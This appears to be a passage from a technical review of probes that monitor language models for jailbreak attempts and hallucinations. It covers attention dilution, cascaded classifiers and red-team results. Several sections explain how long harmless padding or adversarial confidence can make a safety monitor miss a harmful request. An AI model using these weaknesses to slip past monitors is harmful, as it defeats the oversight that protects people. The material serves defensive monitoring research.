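They tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges in which people tried to get past Claude's safeguards to obtain information related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They set every threshold so that the monitor would refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of ordinary conversations. Probes trained with neither averaging nor softmax weights let through the most attacks. Adding either one helped, and using both worked best, better than both versions of the cumulative maximum. A window of about 16 tokens gave the best results.

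The best probe read all of the model's layers at once, and about 1.4% of attacks succeeded against it. Probes that read fewer layers consistently did worse. Reading every layer still takes little computation: for a model with 46 layers and 4,096 numbers per layer, Cunningham and colleagues estimate about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters.

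The 1.4% may be too low. An attack counted as blocked if the probe flagged the exchange at any point, even if much of the harmful content had already appeared. The attacks also came from a fixed collection, so nobody could adapt them to this probe. The probe nearly matched a fine-tuned Claude Haiku 4.5 at the same refusal rate on WildChat, but it flagged more harmless scientific questions.

### Technical vocabulary and false alarms

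Scientific conversations are difficult to monitor because sensitive terms keep appearing in harmless text. In *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, He, Sel and colleagues (2026) attribute this problem to the softmax weights, which let a few high-scoring tokens dominate training. Their loss instead uses the mean of the eight highest 16-token average scores and penalizes uneven scores within harmless texts.

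They measured the effect with log-space AUROC, which weights low false positive rates more heavily than standard AUROC does. On questions about chemical weapons, the mean of eight scored 1.2 to 2.1 percentage points higher than the softmax-weighted loss in three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters. The penalty added another 0.5 to 0.7 points. These gains are small, and repeated runs of the new method with Llama-3.1-8B had a standard deviation of 2.8 points.

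The method also requires less evidence than "eight windows" suggests, because the windows overlap. Eight consecutive windows cover only 23 tokens, and one extreme token raises the scores of all 16 windows that contain it by the same amount. The improvement may therefore come from spreading the training signal over more tokens rather than from requiring agreement between separate passages. He and colleagues acknowledge that the method still performs worse in long expert conversations full of technical terms.

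The choice of activations to probe mattered more than the choice of loss. In the chemical tests, using the output of the feed-forward blocks instead of the residual stream raised log-space AUROC by 6.6 to 12 points. Orgad and colleagues had found no significant difference between the two when detecting wrong answers, so this choice probably needs testing for each task.

### How a short passage disappears

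In the earlier six-token example, the attention probe gave the text a score of 2.8. The fifth token had a score of 4 and a query product q·x of 3, while each of the others had a score of −2 and a query product of 0. With N of these background tokens instead of five, the text's score is

f = (4e³ − 2N) / (e³ + N)

It reaches zero at about 40 background tokens. With 999, it is about −1.9, because the telling token's weight has fallen from 80% to 2%.

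The same calculation gives a general condition. Let a text contain m telling tokens with score s and N background tokens with score b, and let the threshold t lie between b and s. If the query product of the telling tokens is higher by a gap g, the text exceeds the threshold only if

g > log(N/m) + log((t − b)/(s − t))

In the example, the last term is log(2/4), or −0.69. A gap of 3 is enough for 40 background tokens, but 999 require a gap of 6.2 and a million require 13.1. Every tenfold increase in the number of background tokens adds 2.3 to the gap the probe needs. A mean-pooled probe always has a gap of zero, so a third of the tokens in this example would have to be telling ones.

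The same arithmetic applies to the model's own attention heads. Bansal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Let's (not) just put things in Context*, prove that a token is guaranteed a fixed share of attention, however distracting the other tokens are, only if its attention score exceeds theirs by a gap that grows with the logarithm of the text's length. *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) shows that when the inputs come from a finite set, every attention weight shrinks towards zero as the number of items grows.

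A probe has such a limit in practice, because its query is fixed after training and activations don't grow without bound. Training on short texts also does little to make the probe learn a large gap, since in the example a gap of 3.9 is enough for 100 background tokens. A probe can therefore do very well on held-out short texts and still fail on long ones.

Dilution pulls the text's score towards that of the background, which causes a missed attack if the background scores below the threshold, as it does here. A long harmless text that happens to score above the threshold causes a false alarm.

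Taking the maximum avoids dilution, but the false alarms described earlier become a severe problem in very long texts. If one harmless token in a million scores above the threshold and token scores are independent, a harmless text of 900,000 tokens would trigger an alarm 59% of the time.

In the Anthropic study *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues (2025) trained a linear probe on averaged activations. They then used it to score single tokens and took the highest value of the scores' moving average. With plain averaging, the probe did worse than a separate classifier that uses 0.6% as much compute as the main model. With the moving average, it performed between classifiers that use 2% and 9%. The probe's direction was the same in both cases, so the gain came entirely from how the token scores were combined.

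### Probes for prompts of a million tokens

Kramár and colleagues trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, using activations from one middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash. The training set had 3,175 examples, none of them long. The test sets included attacks in long prompts and harmless long prompts, which consisted mostly of program code and averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

One of their designs, MultiMax, keeps several heads but replaces each head's weighted average with a maximum:

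f = Σ_h max_j (v_h·x_j)

Here x_j is the activation after a small neural network has transformed it. Background tokens cannot dilute a head's highest score, but each additional head increases the chance that a long harmless text will score high.

The other design, which they selected for further tests, computes the attention-weighted average separately in every window of 10 tokens and takes the highest result. A telling token therefore shares the attention weight with only nine others. In the running example, its window scores 2.1 whether the text has 50 tokens or a million. An isolated token with a high score but a low query product also has less effect than under a plain maximum.

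The table shows the share of long attacks that each probe missed and the share of long harmless prompts that it flagged.

| Probe | Missed attacks | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean-pooled | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 87.88% | 0% |
| Attention, also trained on long texts | 1.34% | 1.17% |
| Maximum per head | 0.4% | 7.76% |
| Rolling attention | 3.03% | 1.23% |

The ordinary attention probe fails in the way the condition predicts. In Kramár and colleagues' results, it raised no false alarms on long texts but missed a great many attacks, even though they write that softmax weighting causes too many alarms on such texts. The same probe missed only 9.98% of short attacks.

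The probe raised no false alarms, so a lower threshold for long prompts might catch some of the attacks it missed. It might not catch many, because dilution also brings the scores closer together. In the example with 999 background tokens, the text scores −1.88 with the telling token and −2 without it, a difference that ordinary variation between texts could easily hide.

Training on long texts solved the problem for the attention probe, but it took 22 times the resources because the activations have to be moved around. With 8,192 numbers per token and two bytes per number, one layer's activations for a million-token text take up about 16 gigabytes, so only a few such texts fit in an accelerator's memory at once. Rolling attention achieves nearly the same error rates without training on long texts.

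The maximum per head caught nearly every attack but also gave many false alarms. Increasing the number of heads from 10 to 20 raised the false alarm rate from 7.76% to 82.14%, although differences between training runs may explain part of the increase. The moving-average method from the earlier Anthropic study missed 1.73% of attacks and had a false alarm rate of 13.55%, so it also worked less well at this length.

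Small differences in the first column mean little. The percentages are consistent with a test set of 231 long attacks, so 3.03% would be seven misses and 0.4% would be one. The results also depend on the threshold. Kramár and colleagues set it on separate data by minimising a weighted error in which false alarms on ordinary traffic counted 10 times as much as missed attacks. When they cut the weight on misses to a fifth of that, rolling attention missed 9.96% of long attacks and flagged 0.37% of harmless prompts.

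Handling long texts did not make the probe robust in general. Rolling attention missed 26% of attacks spread over several turns and 42% of attacks that a language model had reworded. Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to act as a classifier, missed 14% and 21%. Rolling windows also do not help when the test texts resemble the training texts. On a set of ordinary classification tasks with Gemma 2 9B, the plain attention probe did about as well as the rolling one or slightly better.

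He and colleagues compared rolling attention with Anthropic's softmax-weighted loss. In their chemical tests, rolling attention had a log-space AUROC of 68 to 72%, compared with 73 to 79% for Anthropic's method. But exchanges in their weapons-related data averaged about 3,000 tokens, roughly 1/300 the length of the Gemini prompts. The comparison suggests that Anthropic's method is better for conversations of moderate length, but doesn't show which is better for a million tokens.

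### Updating an attention score as text arrives

An attention probe might seem too slow to use on text as it is generated, since each new token changes the weights of all the earlier ones. Kramár and colleagues show that the probe can get the exact score from two stored numbers per head. One is the current average A, and the other is Z, the sum of exp(q·x) over the tokens so far. When a new token arrives with query product u and score s, the probe computes

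Z_new = Z + e^u

A_new = A + (e^u / Z_new)(s − A)

and can then discard the activation. In practice it stores the logarithm of Z, because Z itself can become too large for the computer to represent. Rolling attention needs only the last 10 tokens' scores and weights, along with the highest window result so far.

After four tokens of the six-token example, Z is 4 and A is −2. The fifth token raises Z to 24.1 and gets a weight of 0.83, so A jumps to 3.0. The sixth brings A down to 2.8, as before.

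When a monitor checks the running score at every token, the position of a passage matters even if the probe has no position bias. If the high-scoring token comes early, the running score is high at that moment, and the monitor can stop the text before later tokens lower it. If 999 background tokens come first, the score never rises above −1.9. Continuous checking can therefore catch a harmful passage before harmless text lowers the score, but it may miss one that follows a lot of harmless text.

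The Gemini study tested only complete prompts, so it doesn't show how well these probes would judge a response while the model is still writing it.

### Passing uncertain cases to a language model

Both companies combine their probes with language models in a cascade, in which a cheap classifier examines everything and an expensive one sees only selected cases. In the version that Kramár and colleagues studied, the probe's score z decides what happens to each prompt:

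- If z is at or below a lower threshold, the prompt passes.
- If z is at or above an upper threshold, the system flags it.
- If z lies in between, a language model decides.

The average compute per text is the probe's compute plus the language model's compute multiplied by the share of texts passed on to it. Since the probe uses almost no compute, a cascade that passes on 5% of texts uses about 5% as much as running the language model on all of them.

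One way to choose the thresholds is to start by sending every prompt to the language model, then step by step have the probe classify the prompts with its lowest or highest scores instead. Each step moves the threshold at whichever end adds less error per language model call avoided. Error can fall at first, because the probe is sometimes right where the language model is wrong.

This is why a cascade can outperform its stronger part. Suppose the probe sends 10% of harmless texts and 98% of harmful ones to the language model, which on its own wrongly flags 1% of harmless texts and misses 10% of harmful ones. If their errors were independent and the language model made the final decision on every text it received, the cascade would flag 0.1% of harmless texts, a tenth as many as the language model alone. It would miss 11.8% of harmful texts instead of 10%, but the operator could then lower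 the language model's threshold to catch more of them. Real errors overlap, so the actual gain is smaller.

Kramár and colleagues found that a cascade of their rolling attention probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower overall error than either alone while passing fewer than 10% of prompts on to Gemini. Even at about a fiftieth of Gemini's cost, the cascade had a lower error than Gemini. However, the uncertainty ranges of most of the settings they compared overlap. They also plotted error against cost by trying different thresholds on the test data, which tends to make the best threshold look better than it is.

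Anthropic's system combines the two classifiers differently. The probe never blocks an exchange by itself. If its score passes a threshold, a fine-tuned Claude Haiku 4.5 also scores the exchange, and the final score is

0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

With a probe score of 2 and a classifier score of −3, the result is −0.25. A low classifier score can therefore outweigh a mildly high probe score, but a very high probe score still affects the result. Cunningham and colleagues found that, on attacks, the probe's scores correlated less with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores did with each other. This fits their finding that adding the probe to a classifier improved detection more than adding a second classifier did.

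Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a month-long background trial of the system on Claude Sonnet 4.5's real traffic, starting December 1, 2025. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the rest of the system. The complete system flagged 0.05% of all traffic, or fewer than one in a hundred of the exchanges passed on. The safeguards used about an eighth as much computation as an earlier Anthropic cascade, which had a small language model in place of the probe. The paper estimates that applying the system to traffic of the larger Claude Opus 4 would add roughly 1% to computation.

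The 0.05% is an upper limit on the share of traffic that the system flagged wrongly, and it doesn't measure how many harmful exchanges the system missed. Cunningham and colleagues contrast it with the 0.38% reported by Sharma and colleagues, but that figure came from a sample of 5,000 conversations and a different set of classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues' own reconstruction of the older design refused 0.073% of traffic, and the cascade without a probe refused 0.036%. The clear benefit of the probe is therefore its low compute use, not fewer refusals.

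There is less evidence on how well the system resists attacks. In an estimated 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts, testers found one method that obtained detailed answers to most of the target questions. They had found five such methods in 569,000 attempts against the cascade without a probe. At that rate, they would have found 1.7 on average in 198,000 attempts, so finding one is not evidence that the new system is harder to break. But it suggests that the large reduction in compute didn't make it much easier to break.

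If attackers can make the probe in a cascade confident that a text is harmless, the text never reaches the stronger classifier. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues raise this concern about their own early cascade. It slightly outperformed its strongest classifier on a fixed test set, but they warn that such a gain may not hold against attackers who adapt.

Language models can also miss harmful content in long texts. Chen, Wu and Hu (2026), in *LongGuard*, placed short harmful passages in neutral text from Wikipedia and tested 15 configurations of language models built to detect harmful content on the resulting texts. As the texts grew from 256 to 32,768 words, the share of harmful texts caught fell by an average of 50 percentage points, with drops ranging from 15 points for the most robust model to 86 for the least robust.

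To separate the effect of dilution from that of length, Chen and colleagues also filled the long texts with copies of the harmful passage. Detection fell by only 18 points, from 85% to 68%. In six models they examined more closely, the share of the deciding token's attention that went to the harmful passage fell by a factor of three to five in the diluted texts. So attention weights that spread out over a long text are a problem inside these classifiers as well as in attention probes.

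More capable models seem to handle long texts better. In the Gemini tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 6% of long attacks and 9% of short ones, while the smaller Flash-Lite missed 55% of long attacks and 11% of short ones. An operator who chooses a small model for the second stage to save money should therefore test it separately on long texts.

Chen and colleagues improved detection without further training by splitting texts into chunks and checking each one, so that a harmful passage makes up more of the classifier's input. When they chose chunk settings by text length, the six models' average result across five benchmarks improved by 22%. However, if one flagged chunk is enough to flag the text, each extra chunk adds another chance of a false alarm, as each extra token does when a probe takes the maximum score over tokens.

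## Probes that read the model's own attention

Chen and colleagues measured how much of a classifier's attention went to a harmful passage. A probe can also use attention weights like these, which the model computes itself, as input. A head's attention map is a square table in which row *i* lists the weights the head puts on positions 1 to *i*.

Llama-2-7B has 32 layers with 32 heads each, so it produces 1,024 attention maps. For a text of 1,000 tokens, these maps contain over 500 million weights, far too many for a classifier trained on a few thousand examples. Researchers therefore reduce each map to a few numbers per token or per text, usually keeping separate numbers for each head.

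### Grammar in BERT's attention

Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, studied the 144 heads of BERT, an early language model that can attend to later words as well as earlier ones. Their simplest test, which needed no training, treated the word that a head attended to most from a given word as the head's prediction of a grammatically related word. One head linked direct objects to their verbs 87% of the time, and another linked words such as "the" to their nouns 94% of the time. No single head did well on grammatical relations overall.

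They then trained a probe on all the heads together. To find the grammatical parent of word *j*, it gives each other word *i* the score

score(i, j) = Σ_k (w_k α_k(i, j) + u_k α_k(j, i))

where α_k(i, j) is the attention from *i* to *j* in head *k*, and w_k and u_k are learned weights. This probe found the right parent for 61% of words. A baseline that knew only the words and the distances between them reached 58%, so the maps alone were barely better. Combining attention with information about the words raised the result to 77%, compared with 30% when the maps came from a BERT with mostly random weights. Most of what the combined probe used therefore came from BERT's training.

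### The lookback ratio

Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Lookback Lens*, used attention maps to detect contextual hallucinations, which are statements that the text supplied to the model doesn't support. They expected these errors to depend on how much the model attends to the supplied text and how much to its own response. For each head and response token, let P be the average attention per prompt token and R the average attention per earlier response token. The lookback ratio is

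ratio = P / (P + R)

Suppose 10 prompt tokens share 0.6 of a head's attention and 5 response tokens share 0.4. The average attention per token is then 0.06 for the prompt (P) and 0.08 for the response (R), so the ratio P/(P + R) is 0.06/0.14, or about 0.43. The ratio is below 0.5 even though most of the attention went to the prompt, because it compares averages per token. If the head spread its attention evenly over all 15 tokens, the ratio would be 0.5.

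To score a span, the method averages each head's ratio over the span's tokens and passes the 1,024 averages to a logistic regression. The method is supervised, with the classifier trained on GPT-4o's labels of which passages were unsupported in Llama-2-7B-Chat's answers to 2,655 questions and summaries of 1,000 news articles. Later accounts differ on whether the method is supervised, perhaps because some researchers also use the ratio without training. For example, Ostmeier, Axelrod and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness*, tested a version that just averages the ratio over heads.

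In the trained classifier, a high ratio predicts a supported statement for some heads, while a low ratio does for others. Chuang and colleagues suspect that the latter heads keep a response consistent with itself. Using both kinds of head works better than using either alone. A classifier trained on questions and tested on summaries had an AUROC of 0.853 with all heads and 0.828 with the 100 that had the largest weights of either sign, but only 0.754 with the 100 most positive heads and 0.744 with the 100 most negative.

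The table compares the ratios with a classifier that uses the activations of layer 28. In the harder setting, the detectors classified chunks of eight tokens, which could contain both supported and unsupported text.

| Text judged | Training → test | Lookback ratios | Activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked spans | Questions → questions | 0.912 | 0.914 |
| Marked spans | Summaries → summaries | 0.888 | 0.833 |
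| Marked spans | Questions → summaries | 0.853 | 0.836 |
| Marked spans | Summaries → questions | 0.820 | 0.847 |
| Chunks | Questions → questions | 0.871 | 0.973 |
| Chunks | Summaries → summaries | 0.853 | 0.952 |
| Chunks | Questions → summaries | 0.661 | 0.577 |
| Chunks | Summaries → questions | 0.660 | 0.588 |

On marked spans, neither method is clearly better. On chunks, the activation classifier scores much higher than the lookback-ratio classifier within a task, but lower on transfer. Oddly, the activation classifier's score rises from 0.914 to 0.973 when the task gets harder. This could happen if chunks from the same response were in both the training and test data, because the classifier could then recognise the passage by its topic. Lookback ratios contain little about topic, so they would gain less from this overlap. The transfer results are probably a better guide, and on chunks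 they are poor for both methods.

Chuang and colleagues also used the classifier to guide writing, which gives stronger evidence for the ratios. The ratios cannot help choose a single token, because the model computes the attention for a step before it picks the token, and every candidate therefore has the same ratios. Instead, the model sampled eight continuations of eight tokens each, and the one with the best classifier score was kept. With a classifier trained on one set of news summaries, this raised the share of correct summaries on another set from 49.0% to 58.6%. Choosing with the layer-28 classifier left the share at 48.9%.

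### How widely a head spreads its attention

Unlike the lookback ratio, entropy measures how widely attention spreads, regardless of which tokens receive it. For a row of attention weights p₁ to pₙ, the formula used earlier for semantic entropy gives 0 if one token gets all the attention and log n if all tokens get the same amount.

Ostmeier and colleagues use a related quantity, 1 − Σ pᵢ². It is 0 when one token gets all the attention, 0.9 when ten tokens share it equally and 0.999 when a thousand do. They chose it because it measures how sensitive a head's weights are to its raw scores. The softmax function turns the scores xᵢ into weights pᵢ, the derivative of pᵢ with respect to xᵢ is pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), and these derivatives add up to 1 − Σ pᵢ². A small value means small changes to the scores would hardly alter the weights. They hypothesise that training has settled such heads, and that widely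 spread attention suggests an answer not backed by well-learned associations.

Their direct test of this idea found only a small effect. They compared successive training checkpoints of OLMo-2-1B on 1,000 trivia questions. On the examples the model had learned most between checkpoints, the measure fell by 0.0035 relative to a control group.

Head entropy was a better detector than that result might suggest. Averaged over heads and tokens without any training, it predicted correct answers with a mean AUROC of 0.736 across five models and five datasets. The untrained lookback ratio averaged 0.586 and fell to 0.376 on mathematics, where reversing its direction would have worked better. When Ostmeier and colleagues trained and tested probes on the same dataset, head entropy scored 0.867, activations 0.868 and lookback ratios 0.818.

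How head entropy compares with activations on new datasets is less clear, because the paper's figures are hard to reconcile. It reports that moving to another dataset lowered the entropy probe's score by 0.131 and the activation probe's by 0.299, which would leave the activation probe at about 0.57. Elsewhere it gives the transferred activation probe a score of 0.739, no worse than head entropy.

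More and Pawar (2026), in *Attention Dispersion as a Diagnostic Signal for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, measure how much attention entropy varies across layers. At each generated token, they average the entropy over the heads in each layer, then take the standard deviation of these averages. They test whether this measure predicts wrong final answers from small Qwen2.5 models on mathematics problems.

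| Model and problems | Output-based features | Attention features |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters, school problems | 0.690 | 0.699 |
| 1.5 billion parameters, competition problems | 0.626 | 0.675 |
| 3 billion parameters, competition problems | 0.582 | 0.658 |

The AUROCs in the last column come from a trained classifier that received dispersion, the mean and maximum entropy, and a measure of attention confidence, so they don't show how well dispersion works alone. More and Pawar, however, present dispersion as needing no probe training. Length might explain some of the gain, because the highest possible entropy grows with the number of tokens and harder problems tend to have longer solutions. A high maximum entropy could therefore partly indicate a hard problem. The study has no activation probe for comparison.

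### Attention to the preceding token

Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads*, start from a much narrower pattern, a drop in one head's attention to the preceding token. They asked Llama-3.1-8B what King Henry VIII is holding in a portrait, and its answer included a falcon instead of gloves and a dagger. One head attended strongly to the preceding token throughout the answer except at "falcon", where its weight dropped sharply. Averaging over all the heads in the layer largely hid the difference between correct and incorrect answers.

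Their method, RAUQ, needs no labels. In each layer it selects the head with the highest average attention to the preceding token, then computes a confidence for each response token:

c_i = αP_i + (1 − α) a_i c_{i−1}

P_i is the probability the model assigned to the token, a_i is the selected head's attention to the preceding token, and α is 0.2 for models without instruction training. If P_i is 0.9 and the previous confidence is 0.5, the new confidence c_i is 0.42 when a_i is 0.6 and 0.22 when a_i is 0.1. Confidence can therefore fall even when the model gives a token a high probability. To score the whole response, the method averages −log c_i over the tokens for each middle layer and takes the highest result.

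On 12 datasets with Llama-3.1-8B, RAUQ had a mean prediction-rejection ratio of 0.413. Stacey and colleagues used the same measure, which is computed here over the first half of the discarded answers. Without the attention term, the ratio was 0.330, so attention added information that the probabilities lacked. Vazhentsev and colleagues report that supervised methods did slightly better than RAUQ on data like their training data and much worse on other data.

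### Attention that a token receives

The features described so far use the rows of an attention map. In *Hallucination Detection using Multi-View Attention Features*, Ogasa and Arase (2025) also use the columns, which contain the attention each token receives. They expected that later tokens would give little attention to an invented detail, or that only a few tokens would attend to it. For each token and head, they compute the average attention the token receives, the entropy of that attention, and the entropy of the attention the token gives.

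A token's column, which holds the attention it receives, needs a correction for position. If position *i* spreads its attention evenly, each token gets 1/i, so tokens receive less from later positions. Ogasa and Arase therefore multiply each weight by *i*, so that an even share always counts as 1. A weight of 0.1 then counts as 1 at position 10 and as 20 at position 200. A token's column is also incomplete until the rest of the text has been written, so these features suit finished responses better than live monitoring.

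A small transformer trained on attention features to mark hallucinated tokens had a higher F1 score than a fine-tuned language model on descriptions of structured data (55.3% against 50.4%) and on summaries (44.5% against 41.6%), but a lower one on question answering (56.3% against 59.7%). The paper did not test an activation probe.

Lookback ratios did very badly in the same study, with an F1 of at most 20.5% on question answering and almost zero on the other two tasks. This conflicts less with Chuang and colleagues' results than it seems to. F1 depends on a threshold, and because hallucinated tokens were rare, the lookback classifier learned to label nearly everything as supported. It could still have ranked the tokens fairly well. Ogasa and Arase also took the attention maps from a model processing text that other models had generated.

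### Eigenvalues of an attention map

Binkowski, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination Detection in LLMs Using Spectral Features of Attention Maps*, treat each map as a network in which tokens are points and attention weights are the strengths of the links. A standard tool for studying networks is the Laplacian matrix,

L = D − A

where A is the attention map. D is zero except on its diagonal, whose *i*-th entry d_i is the average attention that token *i* receives from itself and all later positions.

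The eigenvalues of L are the numbers λ for which the determinant of L − λI is zero, where I is the identity matrix. Finding them is normally expensive for a large matrix. But in a causal model no token attends to later ones, so A has only zeros above its diagonal, and so does L. The determinant of such a lower-triangular matrix is the product of its diagonal entries, which gives

(L₁₁ − λ)(L₂₂ − λ) … (Lₙₙ − λ) = 0

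The eigenvalues are therefore the diagonal entries themselves, d_i − a_ii, where a_ii is token *i*'s attention to itself.

For example, if three tokens have the attention rows (1, 0, 0), (0.7, 0.3, 0) and (0.5, 0.2, 0.3), the first token receives an average attention of 0.73 and has a self-attention of 1, so its eigenvalue is 0.73 − 1 = −0.27. The second receives an average of 0.25 and has a self-attention of 0.3, so its eigenvalue is −0.05. The last token's eigenvalue is always 0 because no other token can attend to it, so the average it receives equals its self-attention.

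Binkowski and colleagues chose the Laplacian because they suspected that hallucinations come from bottlenecks in the flow of information between tokens. But each eigenvalue works out to be just the attention a token receives minus the attention it gives itself, so good results with these features are weak evidence for bottlenecks.

The method sorts each head's eigenvalues, keeps the largest 5 to 100, compresses the combined list to 512 numbers and trains a logistic regression. Sorting discards the positions, so the probe gives one score per text. Binkowski and colleagues tested it on answers by Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.2-3B and Phi-3.5 to six sets of questions, with GPT-4o-mini judging correctness. On trivia with Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC was 0.889, compared with 0.843 for the eigenvalues of the attention map itself, which are the weights each token gives itself. The Laplacian features did best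 in 14 of 18 combinations of model and dataset. All the competing methods used attention, so the comparison doesn't show whether the Laplacian features can beat an activation probe.

### Models the probe was not trained on

A probe with one weight per head does not transfer directly to another model. To transfer one, Chuang and colleagues fitted a linear map from the 1,600 heads of Llama-2-13B to the 1,024 heads of the 7B version. On marked spans, the smaller model's classifier scored 0.735 to 0.806 on the larger model, compared with 0.840 to 0.933 for classifiers trained on the larger model itself.

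A head's number has no fixed meaning, because reordering the heads in a layer, along with the matching parts of the matrix that combines their outputs, leaves the model's behaviour unchanged. *LEMON* (Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues, 2026) compared Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, which both have 32 layers of 32 heads. When both models wrongly wrote that a restaurant opened from Monday to Sunday, their lookback ratios at "Sunday" had a correlation of 0.04 across heads with the same layer and number. Over 104 hallucinated tokens that the models shared, the correlation never exceeded 0.19.

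LEMON is a monitor whose score doesn't depend on the order of the heads. It turns a text into a graph with one node for each group of eight response tokens and one for the whole prompt. The edges hold the attention weights from every layer and head. In the version that did best on hallucinations, the monitor applies the same small network to each head separately, passes information along the edges, then averages over all heads and layers. It also receives the probability the model gave each token.

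Bar-Shalom and colleagues tested LEMON on each of six models after training it on the other five. The table gives the mean AUROC for detecting hallucinations in three tasks with supplied text.

| Monitor | Mean AUROC on the unseen model |
|---|---|
| LEMON | 0.694 |
| LEMON without token probabilities | 0.656 |
| Token probabilities alone | 0.598 |
| Lookback ratios after matching heads | 0.571 |
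| Lookback ratios | 0.515 |
| Activations from layer 24 | 0.514 |

The activation probe was bound to do badly here because it received raw activation vectors, padded to a common length. Entry 500 of an activation, like head 13, has no fixed meaning across models. A probe on features that are comparable across models, such as those of Bakker and Louizos, would be a fairer comparison. The result shows that attention maps contain some signal that carries over between models, but an AUROC of 0.694 is too low to use that signal alone for monitoring.

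On ten further models and open questions without supplied text, LEMON averaged 0.677 and token probabilities 0.538, but each test set had at most 100 examples. A variant that mixes information between heads also predicted from the prompt alone whether an attempt to bypass a model's safeguards would succeed, with an AUROC of 0.650, compared with 0.585 for a simple measure of attention to the system prompt. Monitoring Llama-2-13B added 6–8% to generation time, mainly because the model must use a slower form of attention that outputs the attention maps and because the network needs constant updating.

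### Probing what a head outputs

An attention map doesn't include the information that a head retrieves. That information is in the head's output, which is a weighted sum of transformed token vectors. Suppose a meeting is in Paris in one prompt and in Lyon in another, and a head puts 0.8 of its attention on the city in both cases. The two maps can be identical, while the outputs differ because the cities have different vectors. If the model then writes "Rome", the lookback ratio may be high in both cases, since the model attended to the prompt.

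Li and colleagues probed these output vectors, so their probes could use the content that a head retrieved. Each head of LLaMA-7B outputs 128 numbers, whereas the lookback ratio gives one per head. An output probe also provides a direction for steering. Li and colleagues shifted the outputs of selected heads along such directions while Alpaca, a model derived from LLaMA, generated text. This raised its share of truthful answers on a test of common misconceptions from 32.5% to 65.1%.

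Attention maps contain information that output vectors lack, because different patterns of attention can produce the same vector. For detecting contextual hallucinations, Chuang and colleagues found little difference between the combined outputs of the attention heads and the residual stream. Maps are a more distinct source of information than head outputs. Because maps leave out content, probes trained on them may even transfer better, since a probe with little topic information is less able to learn which topics went with errors in training.

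### Idle attention and text length

A head's weights must add up to 1 even when it has nothing useful to retrieve. In BERT, Clark and colleagues found that over half of the attention in layers 6 to 10 went to a marker that separates passages, compared with about 1/64 if attention were spread evenly. The marker didn't seem to be collecting a summary of the text, because in these heads over 90% of the marker's own attention went to itself and its other copy. From layer 5 on, small changes in the attention to the marker hardly affected BERT's predictions. Clark and colleagues concluded that heads put their attention on the marker when their usual function doesn't apply.

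In text-generating models, the first token often plays this role and is then called an attention sink. It is the only token that every position can attend to. Because the first token is part of the prompt, the lookback ratio counts attention to it as attention to the supplied text.

Suppose a head puts 0.8 of its attention on the first of 500 prompt tokens, a total of 0.05 on the other 499, and a total of 0.15 on 100 response tokens. The ratio is 0.53, which looks like a balance between prompt and response. Excluding the first token lowers it to 0.06. Entropy has a similar problem. If the first token gets 0.95 of the attention, 1 − Σ pᵢ² is below 0.1. Ostmeier and colleagues would take this as a sign of well-learned associations, although the head may be doing nothing.

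One remedy is to multiply each attention weight by the length of the transformed vector it applies to, so that a token with a small vector counts for less. Ogasa and Arase tried this because earlier research had found that frequent tokens often get high weights but have small vectors. The change raised F1 on summaries from 42.7% to 44.5% and made almost no difference on the other two tasks. Their features covered only attention within the response, so they did not test sinks at the start of the prompt. Unlike an untrained average over heads, a trained probe can partly compensate for a sink by giving the affected head a different weight.

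Lookback ratios also depend on the lengths of the prompt and response. In the earlier example, the prompt got 0.6 of the attention and the response 0.4, for a ratio of 0.43. With the same shares but 1,000 prompt tokens instead of 10, the ratio falls to 0.007. With 10 prompt tokens and 200 response tokens, it rises to 0.97. If a head always splits its attention between prompt and response in the same way, its ratio rises as the response gets longer, and a probe can use the ratio to estimate how far the response has progressed. If errors tend to come late in the training responses, the probe may learn position instead of faithfulness. A classifier given only the prompt length and the token's position would show how much of a probe's score could come from those two factors.

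## Following a model's answer as it reasons

Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before they answer. A probe applied once to the finished text can estimate whether the answer is right. Applying the probe at every point in the text can also suggest when the model settled on its answer, whether that answer changed and which steps it depended on. The written reasoning shows these things only incompletely, and the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

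### Predicting the answer partway through

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tracked the answers of DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS (120 billion) on multiple-choice questions with four options. The questions came from MMLU-Redux, which covers 57 subjects and mostly tests recall, and GPQA-Diamond, which has 198 graduate-level science questions that usually take several steps of reasoning.

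They used three methods to predict the model's final answer, right or wrong, from the beginning of its reasoning:

- An attention probe pools the activations of all tokens so far and gives each option a probability.
- Forced answering cuts the reasoning off, adds text that starts the answer, and records the model's probabilities for the four options.
- A text reader, Gemini 2.5 Flash, sees the question and the reasoning so far. It predicts an option, or returns "N/A" if the reasoning doesn't yet favour one.

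A probe trained only on complete responses could learn to rely on tokens near the end, where the answer usually appears. Boppana and colleagues therefore trained theirs on random prefixes of responses. If a response of 2,000 tokens ends in B, one training example might stop at token 300 and another at token 1,400, both labeled B. At an early position, the probe can at best forecast how the response will end, as with the shared openings of harmful and harmless texts.

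Averaged over all positions, the best attention probe predicted R1's final answer on MMLU-Redux 88% of the time. A linear probe that read one token at a time was right only 32% of the time, against about 25% for guessing. Boppana and colleagues conclude that most tokens don't carry the answer, so a probe has to use the few earlier ones that do. They tuned the training settings for the attention probe, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

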